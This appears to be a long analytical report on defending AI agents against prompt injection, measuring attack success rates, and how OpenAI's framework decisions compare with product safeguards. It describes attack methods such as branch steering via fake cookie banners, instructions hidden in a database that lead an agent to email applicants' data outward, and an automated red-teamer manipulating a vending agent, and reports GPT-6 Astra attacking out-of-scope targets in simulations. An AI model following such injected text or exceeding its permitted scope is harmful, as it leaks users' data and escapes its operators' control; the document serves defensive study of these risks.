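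This makes the agent less flexible, because the planner has to set out every step before anyone has read the material. It cannot plan for a request like "do what the organiser's email asks". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss across five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

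*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Results depend on preparation, because CaMeL's planner must be given the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions before their tests.

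Agents that work from screenshots are even harder to protect, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which the planner writes a program with branches for what might appear. Each plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for text-based tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 57% when given five attempts at each and 28% with a single attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

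An attacker can still choose which of the plan's existing steps the agent takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most browsing plans include a step to dismiss cookie notices. If an advertisement imitates such a notice, the quarantined model classifies it as a cookie banner and the program clicks it, which takes the agent to the attacker's site. Cross-checks by other models did not reliably prevent this.

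The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the sending agent. The sending agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Adding a separate channel for untrusted data fixed the flaw but lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average.

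### Model safeguards and product safeguards

Training stays with a model wherever developers use it. Most of the other safeguards belong to a particular product. The Frontier Model Forum assigns the work accordingly: the model's developer works on resistance to injection, while the company that deploys an agent can add sandboxing, restricted access and monitoring. Suppose a shop builds its own purchasing agent on a model that it reaches through an API, the interface through which outside software calls a model. Following that division, it would receive roughly this:

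| Safeguard | Where it operates | What the shop receives |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Model | Included |
| Content and action classifiers | Mostly the product | Must build them or adopt existing ones |
| Limits on network, sites and memory | Product and its servers | Must set them |
| Confirmation and supervised modes | Product, with some training in the model | Must build the screens and rules |
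| Patching | Model and product | Gets improved models, but not fixes to someone else's product |

The shop can borrow some of this work, since OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and policy. But the shop can't infer much about its own agent from a good test result for the model. OpenAI notes that its injection-training tests for ChatGPT agent measured the model's behaviour without the other safeguards. An outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 likewise left out the protections built into the companies' Chrome extensions. Protection may also differ between users of the same product. When auto mode became the default for Claude Code on consumer plans, it remained optional for people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider.

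Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has built a risk-management method around this dependence on setting. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) use "capability" to mean what an agent system can do with its tools and access, such as executing a payment or publishing an official statement, whereas frontier safety frameworks use the word for a model's dangerous abilities. Under the GovTech method, a modest model that can make payments unsupervised needs stricter controls than the same model limited to searching the web.

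A simple calculation shows how much permissions can matter. The expected loss from a number of attacks is:

attacks × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose two shopping agents each face 10,000 attacks. The first uses a strong model that follows one attack in 1,000, and each successful attack can charge $2,000 to its card. The second uses a weaker model that follows one in 100, but it pays with a prepaid card holding $50.

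First agent: 10,000 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $20,000

Second agent: 10,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $5,000

The second agent is ten times easier to fool than the first but loses only a quarter as much. A test of the two models alone would rank the first agent's model as safer.

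## What the published measurements show

Developers publish only one of the three numbers in that calculation, the share of attacks that succeed, which testers call the attack success rate. It fell substantially between late 2025 and autumn 2026, but it depends heavily on who attacks, how many times and through which product, and each developer makes those choices differently.

### What an injection test consists of

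To test whether strangers can hijack a browser agent, a tester builds an environment, for example a copy of a hotel site with a search page, guest reviews and a checkout. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as finding a room with parking, then chooses a harmful goal, such as sending the user's email address to an outside server, and a place where the attacker may write, such as one of the reviews. The attacker writes text there, the agent runs, and a grader checks whether the address reached the server.

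Every part of this set-up affects the result. An agent does better in environments its developer used for training, so careful testers hold some back. The attacker may be a stored list of old attacks, a person, or a program that uses each failure to rewrite its text. The tester may allow one try or two hundred, and may run the model alone or the whole product with its filters and confirmations. Scoring may rely on a program that verifies whether data left the environment, which is hard to dispute, or on a second model's reading of a transcript, which requires judgement. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses deterministic checks to score long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

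Testers count successes in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten environments and succeeds five times in total. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all five successes came in one environment and 50% if they came in five different environments.

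### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again at almost no cost. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a success rate of 0.5% and 100 tries:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

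An attack that fails 199 times out of 200 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and more than a 99% chance in 1,000 tries.

Real attempts are not independent, because some environments are much easier to attack than others. If one environment in 200 fell to every attack and the rest never fell, the rate per attempt would still be 0.5%, but 100 tries against a randomly chosen environment would also succeed only 0.5% of the time, since the later tries would repeat the result of the first. But an attacker who finds out why a try failed can write a better one, and the chance of success may then rise faster than the formula predicts. A developer who notices the attempts may block the attacker or patch the weakness before the hundredth try.

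Two sets of published results show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards as it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

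| Test | Success on one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula fits the results reasonably well at ten tries but badly at a hundred or more. For Opus 4.6, it predicts a 79% chance of success after eight tries, but the real attacker needed 200 to reach that level. Some scenarios evidently resisted nearly every attempt. Still, the success rate rose with more tries in both tests, with or without safeguards. With safeguards on, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases by the 200th try.

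The formula fits even less well when an attacker sends one text to many people. If a poisoned email reaches 100 users of the same assistant, all 100 attempts use the same words on the same model, so they are likely to succeed or fail largely together. The expected number of victims doesn't change, but the attacker is more likely to get either nobody or a great many.

### Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser

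Anthropic published one of the most detailed sets of results alongside Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. VentureBeat reports that professional red-teamers attacked the model in 129 web environments held out from training, with ten tries in each. With thinking mode on (the model reasons at length before acting), 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With thinking mode off and safeguards on, none succeeded.

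Ten attempts in each of 129 environments make 1,290 attempts, so the 31.5% success rate without safeguards is about 406 successes, and 0.5% is six or seven. Seven successes could have come from as few as one environment (0.8% of the total) or as many as seven (5.4%). The 406 successes must have come from at least 41 environments (32%), and probably came from many more.

In this test, the product's safeguards stopped more than 98% of the attacks that the model alone would have followed. According to VentureBeat, these safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and a company that uses the model through the API doesn't get them. Before that company adds its own safeguards, the attack success rate against its agent would be closer to 31.5%.

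Opus 4.8 was also tested in a coding environment, against Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks to the model's behaviour. Single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The browser success rate was more than four times the coding rate without safeguards, but only about a quarter of it with them. Which injection rate to quote for Opus 4.8 therefore depends on the use. The browser rate is more relevant to a shop that wants a purchasing agent, and the coding rate to a bank that wants a programming agent.

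### Why the figures do not make a ranking

OpenAI used a different measure, a robustness score, when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 0.963 for connectors, down from 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking. A score of 0.963 means that 3.7% of the attacks succeeded. Comparing that rate with Anthropic's 31.5% or 0.5% means little, because OpenAI tested attacks it already knew, delivered through connectors, while Anthropic's testers could invent new ones for web pages.

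OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the same problem within one family of models. Pignati's *GPT-5.6 Security* (2026) reports that in June the largest model, Sol, scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks on connectors but 0.910 on a harder test of search and function calling (tool calls). OpenAI added more results on 3 August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks, which the attacker types into the chat, succeeded against Sol. The average was 3.77% when the hostile text arrived through tools or outside content.

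| System | Attack | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Professional red-teamers | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive program | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| GPT-5.5, connectors | Known attacks | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, connectors | Known attacks | About 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, search and function calling | Harder test | 9.0% |
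| GPT-5.6 Sol, outside content | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, chat | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |

Sol's failure rate ranges from zero to 9%, depending on the test. The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also changes between tests. In the August tests of attacks through outside content, Luna, the smallest model, failed least often, at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On search and function calling, Terra did best and Luna worst. Because OpenAI's own tests don't consistently show which of its models is hardest to hijack, a buyer can hardly use them to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

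The success rate of direct attacks is the least relevant to people who use agents, because indirect attacks are the ones that harm them. A product page that advertised 99.95% resistance to prompt injection would be accurate for attacks typed into the chat, but it would mislead users about attacks hidden in emails the agent reads.

Other developers have published even less that can be compared. VentureBeat found that Google had described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injection without giving a number. Meta tested a set of guardrails called LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, and the guardrails cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. That result is useful to anyone considering the guardrails, but it is little help in judging any particular product.

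A common test would remove some of these differences if it fixed the environments, the attacker's budget, the number of tries and the unit of measurement, and gave results both with and without safeguards.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.2 describes the evaluation as a test of robustness to "known prompt injection attacks". OpenAI can run such a test with few resources and repeat it exactly on the next model. But developers train their models on known attacks, so the scores rise towards 100% and stop distinguishing models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that several of OpenAI's indirect injection benchmarks had reached that point by July 2026, with its latest model scoring above 97%.

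Real attackers change their text when it fails, so *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attackers that adapted to each defence. These included search and optimisation programs and human red-teamers. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

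This doesn't mean that nine in ten attacks on a commercial agent would work. The researchers had plenty of computing power and could query the defences many times, whereas a criminal who probes a live product risks being noticed. A product also combines several defences. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a defence which stops nearly all old attacks will also stop new ones.

OpenAI found a similar gap between attackers of different skill. It trained GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer, by having it attack other models and rewarding it when they broke higher-priority instructions. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of an indirect injection arena that human red-teamers had also attacked. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A developer relying on the human result would have missed most of the weaknesses. However, humans are not always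 the weaker attackers, and the 13% may partly reflect how much time each of them spent.

GPT-Red also found a new type of direct attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this improvement comes from OpenAI's use of GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Both this result and the 0.05% figure for direct attacks come from tests with GPT-Red, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. Finding out would require a test by someone whose attacks OpenAI has never trained on.

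In Anthropic's browser-use tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive automated attacker had 100 tries in each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, which made almost no difference, and 1.4% with improved ones. In a later browser test, in May, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 without safeguards, nearly four times the rate for Opus 4.5. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic moved to stronger attackers or harder environments, since Opus 4.8 did better than older models in the same test. For example, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer learns more about its product from a harder test, even though the published result looks worse.

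### Public competitions

Outsiders can supply attacks that a developer's staff would not think of. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, held a large public competition. Participants competed for prize money by trying to make 22 agents disclose protected data, carry out forbidden financial transactions or break other rules in 44 realistic scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Nearly every agent broke its rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

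Gray Swan turned some of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Anthropic has used in several system cards. Its attacks are strong because they have already worked on real models. They also date from a few model generations ago, and each new model has had more opportunity to learn from similar attacks.

A later competition covered only indirect injection and added a requirement for concealment. To count, an attack had to make the agent do the harmful thing and leave no sign of it in the final reply, which is often all a user reads. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to be more resistant, but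 the correlation was weak.

These are the fairest comparisons between developers so far, because the same crowd attacked every model under the same rules, but they have limits. The average combines results from beginners and experts. People trying to win a prize also put in a different sort of effort from people trying to steal money. The participants attacked models in the organisers' environments, which lacked the filters, link checks and confirmations in the products people use. The models tested were also old by the end of 2026.

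The success of prompt injection depends heavily on the task, as a smaller public challenge shows. Its organiser built an email assistant on Opus 4.6, told it never to reveal credentials or follow commands in emails, and invited people to extract a secret. 6,000 attempts failed (Willison, 2026), although the same model gave way in 78.6% of cases after 200 tries at computer use. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training is working, but still advises against any deployment in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

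Statistics support the caution. If n independent tries all fail, the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. For 6,000 tries:

3 ÷ 6,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

An attacker who emailed 100,000 such assistants could therefore still succeed against as many as 50. The real upper limit is higher, because many of the 6,000 emails probably repeated the same few ideas.

### The trend through 2026

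Models released after Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better. In coding, 0.41% of adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the system card. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

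In July, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The closest comparison for the browser result is Opus 4.8's 0.5% rate with safeguards, rather than its 31.5% rate without them, because The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. On that comparison, successful attacks fell from six or seven to none.

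Zero out of 129 also does not establish that the rate is zero. By the same rule as before, up to 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3%, of similar environments could still contain a weakness that the testers would have found. Gray Swan's 2.0% shows that other attacks do work on the same model. The claim in The Decoder's title that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser injection is too strong for a test of this size, though the result is much better than anything Anthropic had reported a year earlier.

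OpenAI's results moved in the same direction. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the GPT-6 Sol figures published on 7 October, which were 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. If OpenAI kept the test the same, the success rate fell in two months by about a quarter for indirect attacks and by roughly four fifths for direct attacks, which are easier to defend against.

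Some newer models resisted attacks less well than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on connectors, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding, as Anthropic acknowledged in its card. In February, Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test. An agent that switches automatically to the newest model could become easier to attack without any change to its own software.

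As scores approach perfection, testers need harder tests. PromptArmor says FrontierBreach, which dates from November, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them. But if it is right, that model gets a perfect score on every other known benchmark, and those scores reflect the age of the attacks as much as the model's resistance to them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also appeared in November, so the figures above for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol are already for earlier models.

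### Unintended actions and wrong purchases

Far fewer people measure what agents do wrong without an attacker than test for injection. Injection tests have a clear criterion, which is whether the attacker's goal was achieved. To score an unintended action, the tester has to decide what the user authorised, which is often unclear.

These events are also rare enough to need very large tests. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious unrequested actions about once in 1,600 tasks. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that a test with only 129 tasks would find at least one:

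1 − (1 − 1/1,600)^129 ≈ 0.08

The agent would look faultless in more than nine out of ten tests of that size. OpenAI could run tens of thousands of tasks because it has records of its own employees' sessions, and few outsiders have similar records.

AISI is one of the few outside bodies to measure unauthorised conduct. In its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave models a cybersecurity evaluation to complete and used other language models to simulate every computer the tested models could reach. Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, whereas monitors in OpenAI's coding simulation had flagged Astra less than half as often as Sol.

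Both findings can be true. AISI switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks and gave the model hacking tasks, whereas OpenAI replayed everyday programming. A model can become more careful with colleagues' files while becoming less careful during a security exercise. A single rate for "unintended actions" would therefore mislead even more than a single rate for injection, and a good result in coding can't substitute for one in email or shopping.

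Purchases have received the least attention. OpenAI's workplace tests counted transactions made without permission, but a permitted purchase of the wrong thing is harder to score. The tester would need a simulated customer with fixed preferences, a shop with realistic traps such as refurbished phones and preselected subscriptions, and a rule for when a price is too high. A test could then report the share of orders the customer would have returned and how much money the errors cost. Without such figures, the $31 egg purchase is a single incident that doesn't show how often agents make purchasing errors.

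In the closest thing to a commercial test, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a selling agent, Vendy, which runs a vending machine in one of the company's offices. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red talked Vendy into cutting prices, asking only 50 cents for something worth over $100, and cancelling an order that a different customer had placed. A shopping agent dealing with a dishonest shop would face the same tactics, with its user's money at stake.

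### Harm in real use

TechRepublic warns that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its tests and not the probability of a breach in production. To estimate that probability, one would also need to know how often agents meet hostile text, and developers do not publish this. Its effect is easy to see with assumed numbers. Suppose a product handles ten million sessions a day and follows 0.5% of the injections it meets. If one session in 100,000 contains an injection:

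10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.005 = 0.5 hijacked sessions a day

If one session in 1,000 contains an injection:

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 50 hijacked sessions a day

The tested rate is the same in both cases, but the harm differs by a factor of 100. Google's scan of the public web counted pages, not visits by agents, so it does not provide the missing number.

Figures for the size of each loss are no better. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. That may help a large company decide how much to spend on security, but it is of little use for estimating the harm to a person whose correspondence went to a stranger, or the harm from the many small errors that nobody would report as a breach.

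Developers could fill part of this gap by using their own records to count how many injections their filters catch per million sessions, how often users undo an action or ask for a refund, and how often an investigation confirms that an agent leaked something. Each count would miss cases, especially thefts that no filter or user noticed. But even an incomplete count, repeated every quarter with the same method, would show whether lower attack success rates in tests are reducing harm to users or more agents and attackers are cancelling out the gain.

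## What a framework determination requires that a product mitigation does not

A developer that knows an agent's attack success rate still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to release. OpenAI has published a procedure for making that decision about the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. For the everyday hazards of agent products, it has published safeguards and test results but no comparable procedure. The system card for ChatGPT agent, which launched in July 2025, covers both kinds of risk, so the two approaches can be compared there.

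ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browsing with deep research, an OpenAI tool that compiles long reports, and added a terminal and connections to sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated the launch as High in the biological and chemical category, which triggered the safeguards that version 2 of the framework requires at that level. The system card covers prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes and disallowed tasks in a separate section, "Product-Specific Risk Mitigations".

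### From test scores to a threshold decision

Under the framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to elicit them.

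The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. In deciding, it considers both the scores and how sound the tests were.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. OpenAI had SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, give the agent ten questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, but it did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the High rating as a precaution, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and several small gains could add up to cross it.

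For product hazards, the published counterpart is a description of each risk. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection could do more damage than in previous launches because the agent had more tools available at once, and it took precautions in response, such as turning off memory. But OpenAI has published no scale of injection risk, so a cautious reviewer could not have moved the product to a higher level that made a set of safeguards compulsory.

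### Matching safeguards to risks

Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI has to identify the plausible ways the severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. For each one, it then chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a result that the safeguard must achieve. A Safeguards Report sets out the risks, the safeguards, the evidence that they work, any notable limitations, and the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place).

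The full report on ChatGPT agent is internal, but OpenAI's published summary describes two routes to biological harm: a novice uses the agent to create a known threat, or an expert uses it to create or modify one. The High threshold concerns only novices, so OpenAI went further than its own definition required. It worked with outside specialists to identify which steps an attacker would have to complete and where AI would help most. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran a two-stage monitor on all the agent's traffic, set up account bans, and offered a bounty to people who found ways around the safeguards.

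The product section has a shorter version of this exercise, a table that matches three risks with their mitigations. It lists six for prompt injection: training, automated monitors and filters, user confirmations, Watch Mode, limits on the terminal's network access, and disabled memory. For the agent's own mistakes, it lists only confirmations and Watch Mode, which both depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI says it left some injection defences off the list because the hazard involves attackers, so its internal analysis may be considerably more thorough than the table.

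### The results at launch

OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and a later one built on o3. Higher figures are better in every row below.

| Test of the model's behaviour | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignores planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
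| Resists theft of data already in its context | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resists theft of data it would have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asks for confirmation before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% | 92% |
| Refuses disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Refuses privacy-invasive tasks | 98.5% | Not given | Not given |

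ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring stray instructions in a visual browser, but worse than the o3 version at protecting data. In OpenAI's active data exfiltration test, where the agent must fetch private material before it can leak it, ChatGPT agent failed in 33% of cases and the o3 version in 25%. The higher failure rate matters because ChatGPT agent has more connected sources to fetch from. On high-stakes financial tasks, the failure rate rose from 2% to 11%.

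OpenAI built the visual-browser tests from scenarios that its red teams had identified, so the cases were harder than average, and the figures don't show that a third of real attacks would have succeeded. The product's other defences may also have more than offset the model's decline, but the card has no figure for the whole product.

The agent asked for confirmation most reliably where an error would do the most harm. It did so in 100% of tests that involved a financial transaction or a change of permissions, and in 99.9% of those that involved a high-stakes message. OpenAI considers the overall figure of 91.0% an underestimate, because the evaluation wrongly counted many correct responses as failures.

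In a smaller manual test, the agent had eight tasks in which it might easily share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. Eight tasks are too few to establish much. An agent that leaked data in a quarter of such tasks would still pass a test of this size one time in ten:

0.75^8 ≈ 0.10

The card gives no pass mark for any of these tests. Readers can compare 67% with 75%, but they cannot tell whether a score of 60% would have delayed the launch or whether OpenAI had set a minimum. The company may well have had internal release criteria.

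### How the biological safeguards compare

The biological safeguards did not always score higher. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote prompts to extract dangerous help, and the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of them. That is close to the 89% for high-stakes financial tasks, but the rates are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty.

OpenAI did more with the biological result, explaining that other safeguards had to deal with the remaining 12% and testing those as well. The first stage of the monitor sorts biological conversations from the rest, and OpenAI tuned it to catch at least 95% of them, one of the few numerical minimums in the card. That stage caught 96%. The second stage, a reasoning model, caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set.

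OpenAI also tested the safeguards together. Sixteen red-teamers attacked a pre-release version of the product and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed each problem before launch or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked universally against early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven.

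Outside firms also attacked the agent with prompt injections, focusing on data theft. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to keep the wording of the attacks secret, but a weaker reason to omit how many succeeded and how many OpenAI fixed. The biological section reports such counts without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

### Accepting the remaining risk

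After reviewing both reports, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. The group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models.

The group found ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI published its reasons. OpenAI argued mainly that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that users who seek dangerous content risk a ban, and that it expected to find and fix jailbreaks that became public. Under its threat model, an attacker would also have to question the agent persistently for weeks or months. OpenAI named other remaining risks, including disputed boundaries between safe and dangerous biology, and users who collect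 harmless-looking pieces of information across several sessions.

An outsider can identify this argument and dispute particular steps of it. OpenAI called the risk from piecemeal collection low because the agent did not significantly help novices in a quiz on biological threats. But OpenAI had designed that study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. The framework also requires strong security controls at High, and the card covers these in only two general paragraphs.

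The product section contains no such argument. OpenAI could not simply have copied the biological one, because a hijacked agent can forward a private document within a single session, before anyone bans an account or updates a filter. A case for accepting the risk of injection would have to rest on other grounds, such as how rarely agents encounter hostile text, how little data each one can reach, or how reliably the remaining defences stop an attack.

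The only restrictions OpenAI says it may revisit are Watch Mode, the terminal's network limits and the decision to disable memory. For Watch Mode, it mentions progress on other mitigations and experience after release, but it sets no test that the product must pass before it lifts any of the three restrictions.

OpenAI has since made its rules for framework risks more specific. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining systemic risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For models covered by the EU AI Act, it promises to update its report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a new integration that makes the model riskier. A comparable entry for ChatGPT agent might have specified how well the agent had to resist data theft before OpenAI turned memory back on.

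### Who takes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. According to OpenAI, leadership can also decide without the group's participation. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, normally for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary.

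This is a modest check on the company, since everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its board. Its main benefit is a record of who was responsible. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary or report a suspected breach of the framework.

Someone at OpenAI presumably also approved ChatGPT agent's defences against injection and mistakes, but the card doesn't identify who did. It may have been the same people. The Safety Advisory Group did consider the safeguards for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, before their launch in September 2026. But OpenAI has published no rule about who must accept the risk that remains after an ordinary product mitigation, or who can overturn that decision.

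A framework determination also has consequences that OpenAI has announced in advance. After its August 2026 determination on Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended its new monitoring system to all use of the model with tools, having previously required it only in training and evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at release. OpenAI has not committed to comparable measures on the basis of any published score on injection or mistaken purchases.

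The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm the situation rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. A product team that relaxes a confirmation rule to match a competitor has no published conditions to meet.

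### Publication and incident reports

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category and the reasons for its deployment decision. For a model beyond the High threshold, it also promises to publish the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

OpenAI's framework does not require it to publish results on agent hazards, but it regularly does. The ChatGPT agent card, for example, includes unflattering comparisons with Operator. Because publication is voluntary, OpenAI can change the tests or drop a measure between launches, which makes it hard to track a hazard over time.

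OpenAI now has a published process for unintended actions that resembles part of a framework. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour by its models. It came with six reports on unexpected or concerning conduct from the previous six months. The process starts after a model has misbehaved, whereas a framework determination comes before release. It also fits simple errors poorly, since an agent that misreads a shoe size has made a mistake but is not obviously misaligned.

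OpenAI also has a broader internal procedure, its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it says covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report. Staff, who may learn of an incident from a support ticket or another user complaint, assess its severity, look for the root cause and decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. A leaked mailbox could plausibly qualify as an incident. OpenAI has not published the plan's severity levels, so outsiders cannot tell how many users an agent would have to harm, or how badly, before the company treated it as a safety incident.

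### The same controls under both systems

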